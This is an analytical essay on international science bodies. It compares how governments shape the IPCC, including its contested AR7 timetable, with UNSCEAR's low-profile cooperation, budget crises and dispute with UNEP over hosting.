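The approval sessions have become harder. In 1990 delegates from 35 countries approved Working Group I's first summary in three days, and participants remembered the meeting as collegial. Many more governments now attend, and Hughes finds that they increasingly treat the sessions as an extension of the treaty negotiations. Delegates fought hardest over Working Group III's contribution to the fifth assessment, where they disagreed about how to divide countries into developed and developing.

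Some critics, among them the climate scientist James Hansen, have long argued that the search for consensus leads the panel to understate the danger. Governments have also softened some summaries. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change during the approval of the sixth assessment's synthesis report, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, which defends the process, accepts that government involvement sometimes weakens the language.

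The usual reply is that governments cannot easily dismiss a text they have approved. John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I, warned that without governments the reports would end up "on the shelf or in the waste bin". The historian Spencer Weart adds that the sentences that survive carry unusual authority because so many interested parties have tried to strike out others. Approval also gives a say to countries with few scientists on the panel. According to Hughes, fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, which has since withdrawn from the panel, supplied 14 per cent.

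Defenders also point out that governments don't edit the chapters and that anyone can read them, but few people do. The IPCC authors Hughes interviewed expected only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. Ministers and journalists read the summary, so softened wording there matters more than blunt wording in a chapter. The charge of caution is weaker against the chapters, because both of the famous errors in the 2007 report were in chapters and exaggerated the danger.

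### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments usually adopt an assessment's timetable without negotiation, according to the research institute Climate Analytics (2025). For the seventh assessment, they have failed to agree on one at six consecutive sessions, starting in January 2024. They disagree about whether all three working groups should report in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at the climate conference of late 2028. The stocktake is a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years.

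At the first of these sessions, in Istanbul, delegates rejected a more radical proposal to replace the huge assessment with a series of shorter special reports. Most governments there favoured finishing the usual reports by the end of 2028, but a few objected strenuously, according to *IPCC*, an article by the climate news site Carbon Brief. The sides have changed little since. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in 2028, writes Basu (2026) in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that it would protect scientific rigour, fill gaps in the research and ease the burden of reviewing.

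Whether the 2028 schedule is rushed depends on when one starts counting. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) calls it unprecedented because the panel chose the authors only in August 2025, which would give them less than three years. Climate Analytics counts the whole cycle, about six and a half years, and considers that similar to the previous two cycles. (The sixth took over seven years, but it ran through the pandemic.) The burden of reviewing is a more convincing objection. A small ministry would have to read three very long drafts almost back to back, and *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* (Hughes, 2024) estimates that only about a quarter of member governments take an active part in the panel's work even now.

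In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, delegates got as far as narrowing seven proposals down to four, which Bomzan lists.

| | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

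They could not agree on any of them, and the panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they had not agreed on a budget either. Some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable over another. The lack of a budget was dangerous because, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained, the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has without one.

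The governments met again online in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten had been able to, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed talks. Early on 4 December the governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and put off the decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March. Skea had said earlier in the year that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so by that reckoning the delay has already given the countries that wanted more time what they wanted.

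In its press release, the panel welcomed the agreement and said that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). A panel that wants good coverage is tempted to present bad news favourably, and it can lose some credibility by doing so.

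### How much is publicity to blame?

Publicity alone doesn't explain the timetable dispute well. The IPCC was already very famous during the sixth cycle, when its 2018 and 2021 reports drew its heaviest coverage up to then. Yet the present deadlock is new, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. The timetable now matters more because it decides whether the reports can inform the 2028 stocktake, which is meant to guide national emission targets and climate finance.

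The four options support this reading. In all of them, Working Group I reports by May 2028, well before the stocktake ends. The governments that want delay are trying to hold back the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear more directly on who should pay and whose fuels will go unsold. If they mainly feared publicity, they would have more reason to hold back Working Group I, whose last report drew record coverage. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Working Group I normally reports first, so any delay falls on the others. But the review comments on the sixth assessment show a similar pattern. Working Group I's first draft drew the most expert comments of the three, but governments sent it the fewest in their final review, 3,158 against 5,777 for Working Group II and 4,954 for Working Group III.

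The pattern also predates the panel's fame. In 1990, the year of that collegial three-day meeting on the physical science, Working Groups II and III had much more trouble with their summaries. The plenary on the combined findings ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other from the podium.

Government control goes back just as far. US officials did not want to leave climate science to an independent body of scientists, so in the late 1980s they insisted that the new panel be intergovernmental. The political scientists Peter Haas and Casey Stevens argue that governments designed it to "keep science on a tight leash". Because the panel needs consensus, a handful of countries can block a timetable. They could do so in earlier cycles too, but nobody blocked one for nearly three years. Government control made the deadlock possible, and the economic stakes gave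 some governments a reason to use that control.

Publicity may still affect how the dispute ends. By November 2026 the timetable had become one of the urgent issues at the UN climate conference, and some people were warning of interference by fossil fuel interests, according to SEJ's *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks* (2026). This attention cannot have caused the deadlock, which began long before, but it may make it harder for any of the governments to back down in Singapore.

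## Does a low profile keep rival governments cooperating?

No government has ever left UNSCEAR, and the General Assembly still passes its yearly resolution on the committee without a vote, while many other UN texts have lost their consensus. The committee's low profile probably explains little of this, because equally obscure texts, including some about radiation, have split the same governments when they involved blame, money or war. A better explanation is that UNSCEAR's findings impose no direct burden on anyone and its members keep it away from subjects they would fight over.

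### Who sits on the committee

The full list of members, by year of entry, shows how far the committee has mixed rival blocs.

| Year | Total | Western countries, Japan and South Korea | Soviet bloc and former Soviet states | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 15 | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Sweden, United States | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico |
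| 1973 | 20 | West Germany | Poland | Indonesia, Peru, Sudan |
| 1986 | 21 | – | – | China |
| 2011 | 27 | Finland, South Korea, Spain | Belarus, Ukraine | Pakistan |
| 2021 | 31 | Norway | – | Algeria, Iran, United Arab Emirates |

UNSCEAR's founding members leaned towards the West, and Czechoslovakia was the Soviet Union's only ally among them. In 1973 the General Assembly added one country from each side of divided Europe. The last two expansions brought in countries that had disputes with existing members, so Pakistan now sits with India, Ukraine with Russia, and Iran with the United States.

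In 2019, Iran was still waiting for its seat on UNSCEAR. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Effects of Atomic Radiation* reports that the yearly resolution invited Iran and the three other candidates to send one scientist each to the next session as observers. The United States had abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran the year before, but no delegation asked for a vote on the invitation.

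UNSCEAR's 2025 session ran from 16 to 20 June, while Israel and Iran were at war, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites within days of its end. Iran still addressed the meeting. UNSCEAR lists Iran, Russia and the United States among the 17 members that paid for their own scientists' travel to the session. A few weeks earlier, China, Iran and Ukraine had backed the same complaint about staffing. Seven Russian scientists later described the session in a Russian journal (Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the 72nd Session of the United Nations Scientific Committee*).

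Membership alone is weak evidence of cooperation, because a seat costs a government little and obliges it to do almost nothing. Mexico and Sudan sent nobody to the 2019 session, the committee's chair told delegates (UN General Assembly, *Summary record of the 13th meeting*, 2020), even though the UN would have paid for one representative from each.

### Resolutions without a vote

The yearly resolution is a better test, because any delegation can demand a vote on it. No delegation did so in the Fourth Committee in 2019 or 2020, according to the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation*, or in 2023 or 2024. Belgium drafted the 2024 text, and the United Nations' *Effects of atomic radiation* (2024) lists Russia and Belarus among the additional sponsors, alongside Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Canada. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted 40 Fourth Committee texts, half of them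 by recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 40 Fourth Committee (Special Political and Decolonization) Texts* reports no vote on the atomic radiation text.

A text passes this way if nobody objects strongly enough to stop it, which is an easy standard to meet. Resolutions on outer space and clearing landmines seem to have met as little opposition that day.

By then, though, the Assembly was reaching consensus less often. Later that month Sweden withdrew a humanitarian resolution that had passed by consensus for 33 years, because the United States and Russia would not drop their amendments to it. The United States also cast the only vote against a text on natural disasters that the Assembly had traditionally adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*. In March 2026 one state even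 voted against an International Coffee Day, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026). A government that wanted to make trouble for UNSCEAR could have done so.

Governments did fight over a different resolution on radiation that December. Belarus had long drafted the Assembly's regular text on the consequences of the Chornobyl accident, and Ukraine now put forward a rival one. Belarus tried to amend Ukraine's version, changing the spelling to "Chernobyl" and deleting the words "of Ukraine" from a paragraph. The amendment failed. Ukraine's text then passed by 97 votes to 8, with 39 abstentions, and Russia, China and the United States all voted against it. (The American vote may have had a separate cause, since the text invoked the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the Trump administration rejects.)

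This fits poorly with the idea that a low profile keeps governments cooperating. Both resolutions dealt with the effects of radiation and came before the same Assembly in the same month, and hardly anyone outside the UN was following either. Governments split over the one that Belarus and Ukraine had turned into a dispute about Ukraine's standing.

### What the delegates argue about

UNSCEAR's own debates are not free of politics either. Delegates make their complaints and then let the resolution pass.

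Some of the complaints are about the science. In 2019 India asked for a reassessment of the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Its delegate cited four decades of research in densely populated parts of Kerala, where natural radiation is high, which had found no extra cancer. Argentina went further in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Atomic Radiation*. Its delegate called the risks of low doses "conjectural" and asked the secretariat to ensure that UNSCEAR's review of cancer studies adhered strictly to the conclusions of an earlier UNSCEAR report. That came close to telling UNSCEAR what to find before it had finished the review. When UNSCEAR approved the cancer annex two years later, it concluded that the evidence for harm at low doses had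 grown stronger.

China and Japan also clashed in the 2023 debate, over Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. The release was making headlines across East Asia, and China had banned Japanese seafood less than two months before. China's delegate called the discharge a matter of global public health and wanted long-term monitoring. Japan's delegate replied that monitoring had found no anomalies and that the radioactive material in the water was far below regulatory limits. Neither asked for a vote, and the Chinese delegate thanked UNSCEAR for its work on the accident. Cooperation held despite the publicity, which suggests that publicity is not what breaks it.

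The most flattering description of the committee in the 2024 debate came from Canada's delegate, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, who said UNSCEAR had continued to win consensus support "in an increasingly divided world". Canada was not neutral, since it had introduced the previous year's resolution while a Canadian scientist chaired the committee. But nobody in the debate gave reason to doubt the claim, and the draft resolution again passed without a vote.

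Russia's delegate said that the committee's work must be exclusively scientific and objected to "political value judgements" in its report, according to the United Nations. She added that attempts to study the radiological consequences of nuclear conflicts would only create "pointless politicized discussions". In the same debate, Ukraine's delegate praised research on how military action might affect nuclear safety.

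The UN General Assembly's resolution has wording that both could accept. In the latest version, *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (2025), the passage on being ready for accidents during military action also requires UNSCEAR to keep strictly to its mandate. The 2024 resolution had a similar provision. Russia could therefore sponsor a text that allows an assessment of a damaged reactor in a war zone and still oppose any study of nuclear war.

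The statements from the October 2025 debate are milder. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) focused on money and filling the secretariat's vacant posts. Japan's *Statement by Mr. IRIYA Takayuki* (2025) described the committee's assessments as independent and based on evidence, and the Holy See (2025) praised its transparent sharing of data. Disputes evidently still arise in the committee's own closed sessions. In Vienna, four months before the debate, Russia used its right of reply, the formal way for a delegation to answer remarks it objects to.

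Several governments have also asked for UNSCEAR to be better known. Belarus said in 2019 that the committee should play a visible part in work on Chornobyl to raise its profile, and in 2023 Canada called its analysis an underappreciated public good that deserved a wider audience. These governments do not seem to think a low profile is what keeps the committee's members cooperating, though they may be wrong about what publicity would do.

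### The American withdrawals of January 2026

For 37 years the IPCC also kept the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia in one organisation, with far more publicity than UNSCEAR. That ended on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN entities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described these bodies as contrary to the country's interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies* (2026) highlights two science-policy bodies among them, the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The president's memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From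 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), names every body, and UNSCEAR is not among them.

UNSCEAR's low profile does not explain why the president withdrew the United States from the IPCC but not from UNSCEAR, because the same list of withdrawals included other obscure bodies. Brussels Signal's *US leaves 66 anti-American, useless or wasteful international organisations* (2026) reports that the United States also left the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which few voters can have heard of. It also left IPBES, which is much less famous than the IPCC.

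A body's subject predicts whether the United States will stay in it rather better than its profile does. E&E News connected the departure from the IPCC with the president's views on global warming, and IPBES works on a closely related subject. UNSCEAR's work on radiation is of some use to an administration that wants more nuclear power. The committee also costs the United States little. At the usual American share of the UN's regular budget, 22 per cent, the country pays about $260,000 of the committee's $1.19 million a year. Officials in Washington may also not have considered UNSCEAR at all, in which case its low profile did help a little.

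Climate change divides governments along different lines from most disputes between great powers. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* reports that in 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution following up the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change. The eight opponents included the United States, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Iran and Israel agree on very little, and three of those five countries are among the world's largest oil producers. Old enemies refusing to work together is therefore not the main reason the IPCC is harder to run than UNSCEAR.

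### Other explanations for the calm

UNSCEAR's chairs often stress how narrow its task is. Gillian Hirth, the Australian scientist who was its chair in 2019, told the Fourth Committee that UNSCEAR had a "purely scientific mandate". This must help, because two governments can accept the same estimate of a dose and still disagree about nuclear power. But narrow factual questions can be contentious too, as the complaints about low doses show, so the mandate cannot fully explain why rival governments cooperate.

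The absence of a treaty probably matters more than a low profile. UNSCEAR's findings don't feed into a negotiation like the one over emissions. Instead, governments use them in their own rules. Pakistan, for example, told the Fourth Committee in 2019 that it developed its national regulations from UNSCEAR's reports and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards. If a finding eventually makes reactors or X-rays more expensive, it does so years later, through rules that UNSCEAR didn't set.

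Governments also choose their own delegates to UNSCEAR, which presumably reassures them that the committee will not surprise them. IPCC members choose their delegates too, but they have still blocked a timetable for almost three years. The two bodies may differ because governments send different kinds of people to them. The Russians who wrote about UNSCEAR's 2025 session work at radiological and nuclear research centres in Chelyabinsk, Obninsk and Moscow. Such people have a professional interest in finishing an annex, and a climate negotiator may not share that interest.

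Rival governments also need one another's data, including records of the Mayak workers in Russia, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the thyroid patients of Ukraine and Belarus. A country that drove another off the committee would risk losing access to records it could not replace.

Another possible reason governments keep cooperating is that UNSCEAR's findings usually suit them. More than two-thirds of the committee's members run nuclear power stations. India's delegate welcomed the 2024 evaluation of public exposure because it found that doses from nuclear power were low, and called it timely given India's plans to build more reactors. But the committee has also approved findings that are inconvenient for the industry, including the 2025 cancer annex, so favourable findings cannot fully explain the cooperation.

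### A separate panel for nuclear war

Russia got its way on nuclear conflict, at least at UNSCEAR. In December 2024 the General Assembly gave the subject to a new panel of 21 scientists, due to report in 2027. France, Russia and Britain voted against creating the panel. Others were enthusiastic, including New Zealand, which welcomed the resolution in a speech to the Assembly in September 2025, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025).

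UNSCEAR was well suited to part of the new panel's work, since it has studied fallout for seventy years. If it had taken that work on, three of its founding members would have sat on a committee whose project they opposed. The panel's creation therefore supports the view that there is little conflict within UNSCEAR partly because the most divisive questions go to other bodies. But it is not a clean test, because the panel covers far more than radiation, including the effects of nuclear war on climate, farming and society, and its mandate came through the Assembly's disarmament committee, where nuclear powers often vote against resolutions.

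A vote in October 2025 suggests the same. The disarmament committee voted on arrangements for a meeting about helping the victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land. The result was 170 in favour, 4 against and 5 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). France, North Korea, Russia and Britain voted against, and China, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States abstained (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, *2025 Resolution*, 2025). These are the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Seven of them sit on UNSCEAR, where they accepted an evaluation that covered former test sites. They apparently will let scientists estimate what the tests did to people but are wary of a meeting that might raise the question of who should pay.

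UNSCEAR's secretariat has cooperated with the scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Like the work on test sites, this suggests that UNSCEAR's members do not rule out all military subjects, but they do object to studies of a future war and to questions of liability.

### Telling quietness from low stakes

Because UNSCEAR is both quiet and cheap to agree with, cases where attention and stakes come apart are more informative than its ordinary record.

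| Case | Public attention (rough) | What governments had at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR resolution, 2024 | Low | Little | No vote |
| UNSCEAR resolution during the Fukushima water dispute, 2023 | High in East Asia | Little in the text itself | Argument, but no vote |
| Chornobyl resolution, 2025 | Low | Ukraine's standing | 97–8, with 39 abstentions |
| Meeting on victims of nuclear weapons, 2025 | Low | Blame and possible compensation | 170–4, with 5 abstentions |
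| Climate resolution, 2026 | High | Emissions and accountability | 141–8, with 28 abstentions |

In these five cases, governments' votes track what they have at stake, much as their objections to the IPCC's reports do. But five cases chosen for contrast are weak evidence, and votes in New York are only an indirect measure of what scientists do in Vienna. Publicity could still make delegates more stubborn once they have something to lose.

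The committee's own sessions would provide better evidence. UNSCEAR's secretariat supplies records of members' opening statements on request. A researcher could combine these with successive drafts of the annexes, if the secretariat released them, and count how often each delegation objected or asked for a delay. If quietness matters more, objections should rise when newspapers cover a subject, whether or not the findings could cost anyone money. If low stakes matter more, objections should cluster around findings that threaten an industry or invite compensation claims, even those with no press coverage.

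A dispute in the United States may soon test whether governments cooperate in UNSCEAR because of its low profile or because little is at stake. *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* (von Hippel, 2026) argues that the administration's hostility to regulation has given visibility to a fringe theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. UNSCEAR's latest cancer annex suggests the opposite, so the committee's findings now bear on an American dispute about the cost of nuclear power, though the committee remains as little known as before. If American delegates begin to resist its work on low doses, or the United States demands a vote in the Fourth Committee, that would be strong evidence that governments had cooperated because little was at stake. If the delegates keep approving annexes that undercut their own government's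 policy, the case that a low profile helps will be stronger, though the habits of scientists who have worked together for years could also explain their cooperation.

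## Is UNSCEAR's low profile a choice, and does it protect the committee?

UNSCEAR has chosen to write for specialists, but its obscurity is only partly a choice, because it has an outreach strategy that it cannot afford to carry out. Its low profile has not protected its budget. Funding shortages led the committee to cancel a session in 2002 and contributed to the postponement of another in 2026, although no government was openly attacking it at either time.

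### Outreach without the staff for it

The committee's written policy is to become better known. According to OIOS, it had a public information and outreach strategy for 2021–2024 and approved another for 2025–2029 at its 2024 session. Yet some of its habits look like a strategy of avoiding attention. It meets in private, and it confines itself to doses, effects and risks, so reporters who want to know what governments should do get no answer from it.

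The new strategy's audiences include the media and the general public, but the three main aims UNSCEAR sets out are narrower. The committee wants to contribute more wherever scientists advise policymakers, inside and outside the UN. It also wants more contact with scientists, diplomats, academics and the professions, and to involve young professionals in its work. It plans to present its findings more attractively, provided this does not make them less rigorous. Achieving all this would make the committee better known among radiologists and diplomats, but would be unlikely to make it famous.

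In June 2025 the committee accepted that the secretariat lacked the resources for even these plans and approved a smaller version of the strategy. It asked member states to spread the findings through their own contacts, and asked members and experts to report the meetings where they had presented its work so that the secretariat could keep a list. The committee's most accessible publication, the radiation booklet in 16 languages, is formally UNEP's, as the UN Information Service notes.

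The budget leaves little room for publicity. According to OIOS, the secretariat spent $269,321 from the regular budget on everything except staff posts in 2024 and 2025 combined, including $101,177 on consultants and printing. In May 2025 it had four staff, one of whom was on sick leave. The IPCC's secretariat had at least as many people working on communications alone in 2021.

UNSCEAR's low profile is only partly a strategy. The committee chose its main audience, but lack of money limits how far it can reach beyond that audience. It is hard to tell how much publicity it would seek with more money. In 2025 it cut its outreach but also postponed new scientific evaluations, so the cut doesn't show that its members thought outreach unimportant.

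### The crisis of 2002

The committee had come close to stopping work once before. Its budget for 2002–03 was $674,000, roughly half that of a decade earlier, according to Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002). The committee cancelled its spring 2002 session and planned to meet only once in the two years. The deepest cuts were to travel and fees for outside consultants, whose analysis formed the core of the committee's reports. This funding had fallen from $180,000 ten years earlier to $52,000 in 2000–01, and the UN then halved it for 2002–03. Norman Gentner, who ran the secretariat, said the consultants were "world-level people" who got "a pittance", and that it had become impossible to function.

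Gentner blamed a general squeeze on UN spending and said the committee had been especially vulnerable because it had no secretary during the budget negotiations. Relations with UNEP did not help. Committee members and others described them to Physics Today in terms ranging from "neutral" to "benign neglect" to "a divorce would help".

Zbigniew Jaworowski, Poland's representative, thought the committee was being punished for stating in 2000 that practically no harmful effects of radiation had appeared among the people exposed to fallout from Chornobyl. He said its activities had almost stopped as a result. He overstated the finding, since the committee's 2000 report counted about 1,800 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. The dates don't fit his theory well either, because about five-sixths of the fall in the consultants' budget had already happened by 2000–01, and the UN would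 normally have settled that budget before the report came out. The last cut could still have been a punishment, but Jaworowski offered no evidence beyond the timing.

Neither explanation supports the idea that a low profile protects a body. If Gentner was right, the committee lost funding partly because it had nobody to argue for it. If Jaworowski was right, officials punished it for its findings even though few voters had heard of it.

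The recovery took years. Brazil, whose scientist Joyce Lipsztein chaired UNSCEAR, planned to raise the committee's plight at the General Assembly in October 2002. UNEP set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions in 2007, following a 2006 Assembly resolution. In 2023 the Assembly agreed to increase the committee's regular budget. In 2025 it was $1.19 million, compared with an average of $337,000 a year in 2002–03, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

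### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

The larger budget did not prevent a second crisis, because the whole UN was short of cash. In a May 2025 letter that UNSCEAR published, Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, told the committee's bureau that the Secretary-General had limited spending to about 80 per cent of approved budgets and frozen recruitment to regular-budget posts until at least the end of August. In 2026 the European Union's delegate told the Assembly's budget committee that unpaid contributions had reached a record $6.5 billion, nearly 76 per cent of the total due, according to the United Nations.

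The freeze affected two junior posts at UNSCEAR, a data analyst and a programme assistant. The Assembly had approved both, and recruitment had begun in April and May 2024. OIOS found that when the freeze took effect on 3 March 2025, the UN had approved candidates for both posts but neither had started work. If hiring had taken nine months instead of more than ten, both might have started before the freeze.

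The secretariat used its trust fund to employ two temporary staff, intending to keep them until the freeze ended. The auditors' figures show that the money ran out before then.

| UNSCEAR trust fund | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Balance on 1 January 2024 | 345,064 |
| Contributions from ten countries, 2024–2025 | 232,656 |
| Spending, 2024–2025 | 490,791 |
| Balance on 31 December 2025 | 86,929 |
| Balance on 31 March 2026 | 3,651 |

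One of the two temporary staff had to leave in January 2026 and the other in May.

To save the 2025 session, Australia, Norway and Sweden had already given money to the trust fund, and 17 members had paid for their own delegates' travel. The committee thanked them but called this way of paying for a session neither predictable nor sustainable. Argentina's delegate had raised a different objection in 2024, telling the Fourth Committee that relying on the trust fund could affect UNSCEAR's independence, according to the United Nations. Ten countries supply the whole fund, so a single large donor could influence which reviews the secretariat has the staff to support. Neither UNSCEAR nor the auditors have reported a case of this.

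The bureau had also been protesting in writing. On 7 May 2025 it warned Andersen that losing any more staff could paralyse the secretariat. It also objected to UNEP's plan to bring in an interim secretary, at director level, just before the June session. As the bureau understood it, the candidate had no background in radiation science. Andersen replied that the temporary appointment would cost nothing extra and that the committee's chair had observed the interviews. On 28 May the bureau asked the UN controller, who oversees the organisation's finances, to spend the director's salary on the two frozen posts instead.

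Representatives of 14 member states, including China, France, Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine, supported the letter to the controller. The representatives of the United States, Russia, Britain and India did not, although all of these countries except India were among the 17 that paid for travel. The supporters sat on a scientific committee and were not finance ministers, and the letter did not end the freeze.

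The auditors shared the bureau's concern about staff shortages but did not support its complaint that UNEP was passing on too little money too late. According to their analysis, the secretariat had received its budget allotments in full and on time.

### UNEP's offer to raise the committee's profile

Elizabeth Mrema, UNEP's deputy executive director, said in a recorded speech at the opening of the June 2025 session that UNSCEAR would come under UNEP's chief scientist from August. She presented the move as a chance to raise the committee's profile, link it more closely with UNEP's programme and help UNEP assess the effects of radiation on the environment. She added that the world was changing and that the committee would have to change too to stay relevant.

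In its report to the Assembly, UNSCEAR objected that this might mean UNEP was planning to have the committee support UNEP's programme, instead of simply servicing the committee. UNSCEAR argued that such a change would conflict with the independent mandate and working methods that had protected its integrity for seventy years. It recalled that when the secretariat moved to UNEP in 1976, UNEP's executive director had accepted that the move must not obscure the committee's accountability to the Assembly. It asked the Assembly to urge the Secretary-General to review whether UNEP was still the most suitable host.

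The members objected to UNEP directing their work, not to publicity. At the same session they endorsed a reduced outreach plan of their own and asked for a progress report on it.

They had good reason to worry about that. UNEP co-sponsors the international radiation safety standards, which draw on UNSCEAR's findings. If UNEP also had a say in what the committee studied, it would influence both the science and the rules based on it. Governments that disliked a rule could then more easily say that the science had been arranged to support it.

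UNEP's position also had some merit. Mrema asked the session to discuss how the change might work, and she singled out radiation in the environment, which overlaps with the wildlife review that the committee itself had called urgent. The secretariat could not fill its posts and might have gained from having a senior official interested in its work. But Mrema spoke less than three weeks after the letter to the controller, when the members had little trust left in UNEP's intentions.

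In a resolution of December 2025, the UN General Assembly gave the committee part of what it wanted. It left the secretariat with UNEP but told UNEP to respect the committee's independent mandate and working methods at all times. It also asked the Secretary-General to assess, as part of the UN80 reform programme, other options for servicing the committee. The European Union had supported such an assessment, saying it could help preserve the integrity of the committee's work.

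In August 2026 the auditors attributed part of the quarrel to poor documentation. OIOS found that much of the 1977 memorandum setting out the committee's place in UNEP was outdated. UNEP had issued a newer one in 2018, but it covered many bodies and did not settle who was responsible for what at UNSCEAR. Nobody tracked the bureau's complaints either, which is partly why they reached the controller and the Assembly. OIOS recommended a document defining each side's role and a formal procedure for resolving complaints. UNEP accepted, but does not expect to finish before early 2028.

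The dispute also delayed the trust fund's work plan for 2025 and 2026. UNEP and the committee's side did not complete it until 4 May 2026, sixteen months into the period. OIOS put the delay down to "differences in approach", which ended after changes of personnel. The secretary had left that February, and the deputy secretary was running the office when the auditors reported.

### Few enemies, few defenders

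UNSCEAR had plenty of political support during the second crisis. In 2024 the General Assembly said it strongly expected the committee to receive its full regular budget. In 2025 it repeated this, asked UNEP to finish hiring for the vacant posts, and said again that the committee needs to meet every year, but the committee missed its May session five months later.

Part of the trouble is that UNSCEAR's supporters praise it in a committee that does not control its funding. The Fourth Committee debates UNSCEAR's work each autumn, but the Fifth Committee handles the UN's budget, as Mexico's delegate pointed out in 2024 in a discussion of working methods. Delegates to the Fifth Committee have hundreds of programmes to consider.

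If UNSCEAR were better known, a newspaper might have reported that the UN's experts on radiation were down to four staff in the same summer that American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran. An embarrassed official might then have exempted two junior posts from the hiring freeze. This is speculation, but it could be checked. UNEP told the auditors that it was requesting exceptions to the hiring restrictions for UNSCEAR, and other UN bodies presumably did the same. If well-known bodies won more exceptions than obscure ones of similar size, then UNSCEAR's low profile has hurt it.

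UNSCEAR's small size probably matters at least as much as its low profile. A department of 200 can lose four people and carry on, but UNSCEAR lost half its secretariat. In both crises the office also lacked a permanent head at a bad moment, during the budget negotiations before 2002 and again in the spring of 2025. In an office this small, one vacancy can leave nobody whose job is to argue for it. A small body with a high profile would have the same weakness, though more outsiders might argue for it.

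UNSCEAR's low profile seems more likely to have protected its mandate than its funding. The General Assembly reaffirmed the committee's functions and independence in 2025, as it had done before, and nobody used the cash shortage as an excuse to narrow what the committee may study. But the low profile has not kept the secretariat staffed, and low stakes would explain the intact mandate about as well.

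### Does the IPCC's fame bring in more money?

The IPCC attracts more voluntary money than UNSCEAR. Governments give it about $9 million a year, while the ten countries that supported UNSCEAR's trust fund in 2024 and 2025 gave a combined average of $116,000 a year. Fame may account for some of this gap, since a government gets more credit for supporting a well-known body. But the IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions because it has no regular budget, and governments want its reports for the climate negotiations. Governments already fund UNSCEAR through their UN dues, and some may see a donation as paying twice.

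The IPCC's income is also easier to take away than UNSCEAR's. Table.Media's *IPCC: Plenary session ends with many unanswered questions* (2026) reports that the American withdrawal had put the panel's budget under significant pressure by the end of March 2026. A government that dislikes the IPCC can stop contributing, but singling out UNSCEAR would be harder because its money is a tiny part of a budget that pays for much else.

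That arrangement exposes UNSCEAR to a different risk. When large contributors fall behind with their UN dues, the committee loses staff along with other UN bodies. The freeze at UNSCEAR would have happened whatever anyone thought of the committee, whereas the American withdrawal from the IPCC was a decision about the IPCC itself. A low profile could at best protect a body against decisions aimed at it.

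How each body recovers also depends on how it is funded. The IPCC has to persuade its remaining contributors to give more. UNSCEAR has started to do something similar. It sent member states its trust fund plan with a letter from Andersen asking for regular contributions, and several countries made provisional pledges in 2026.

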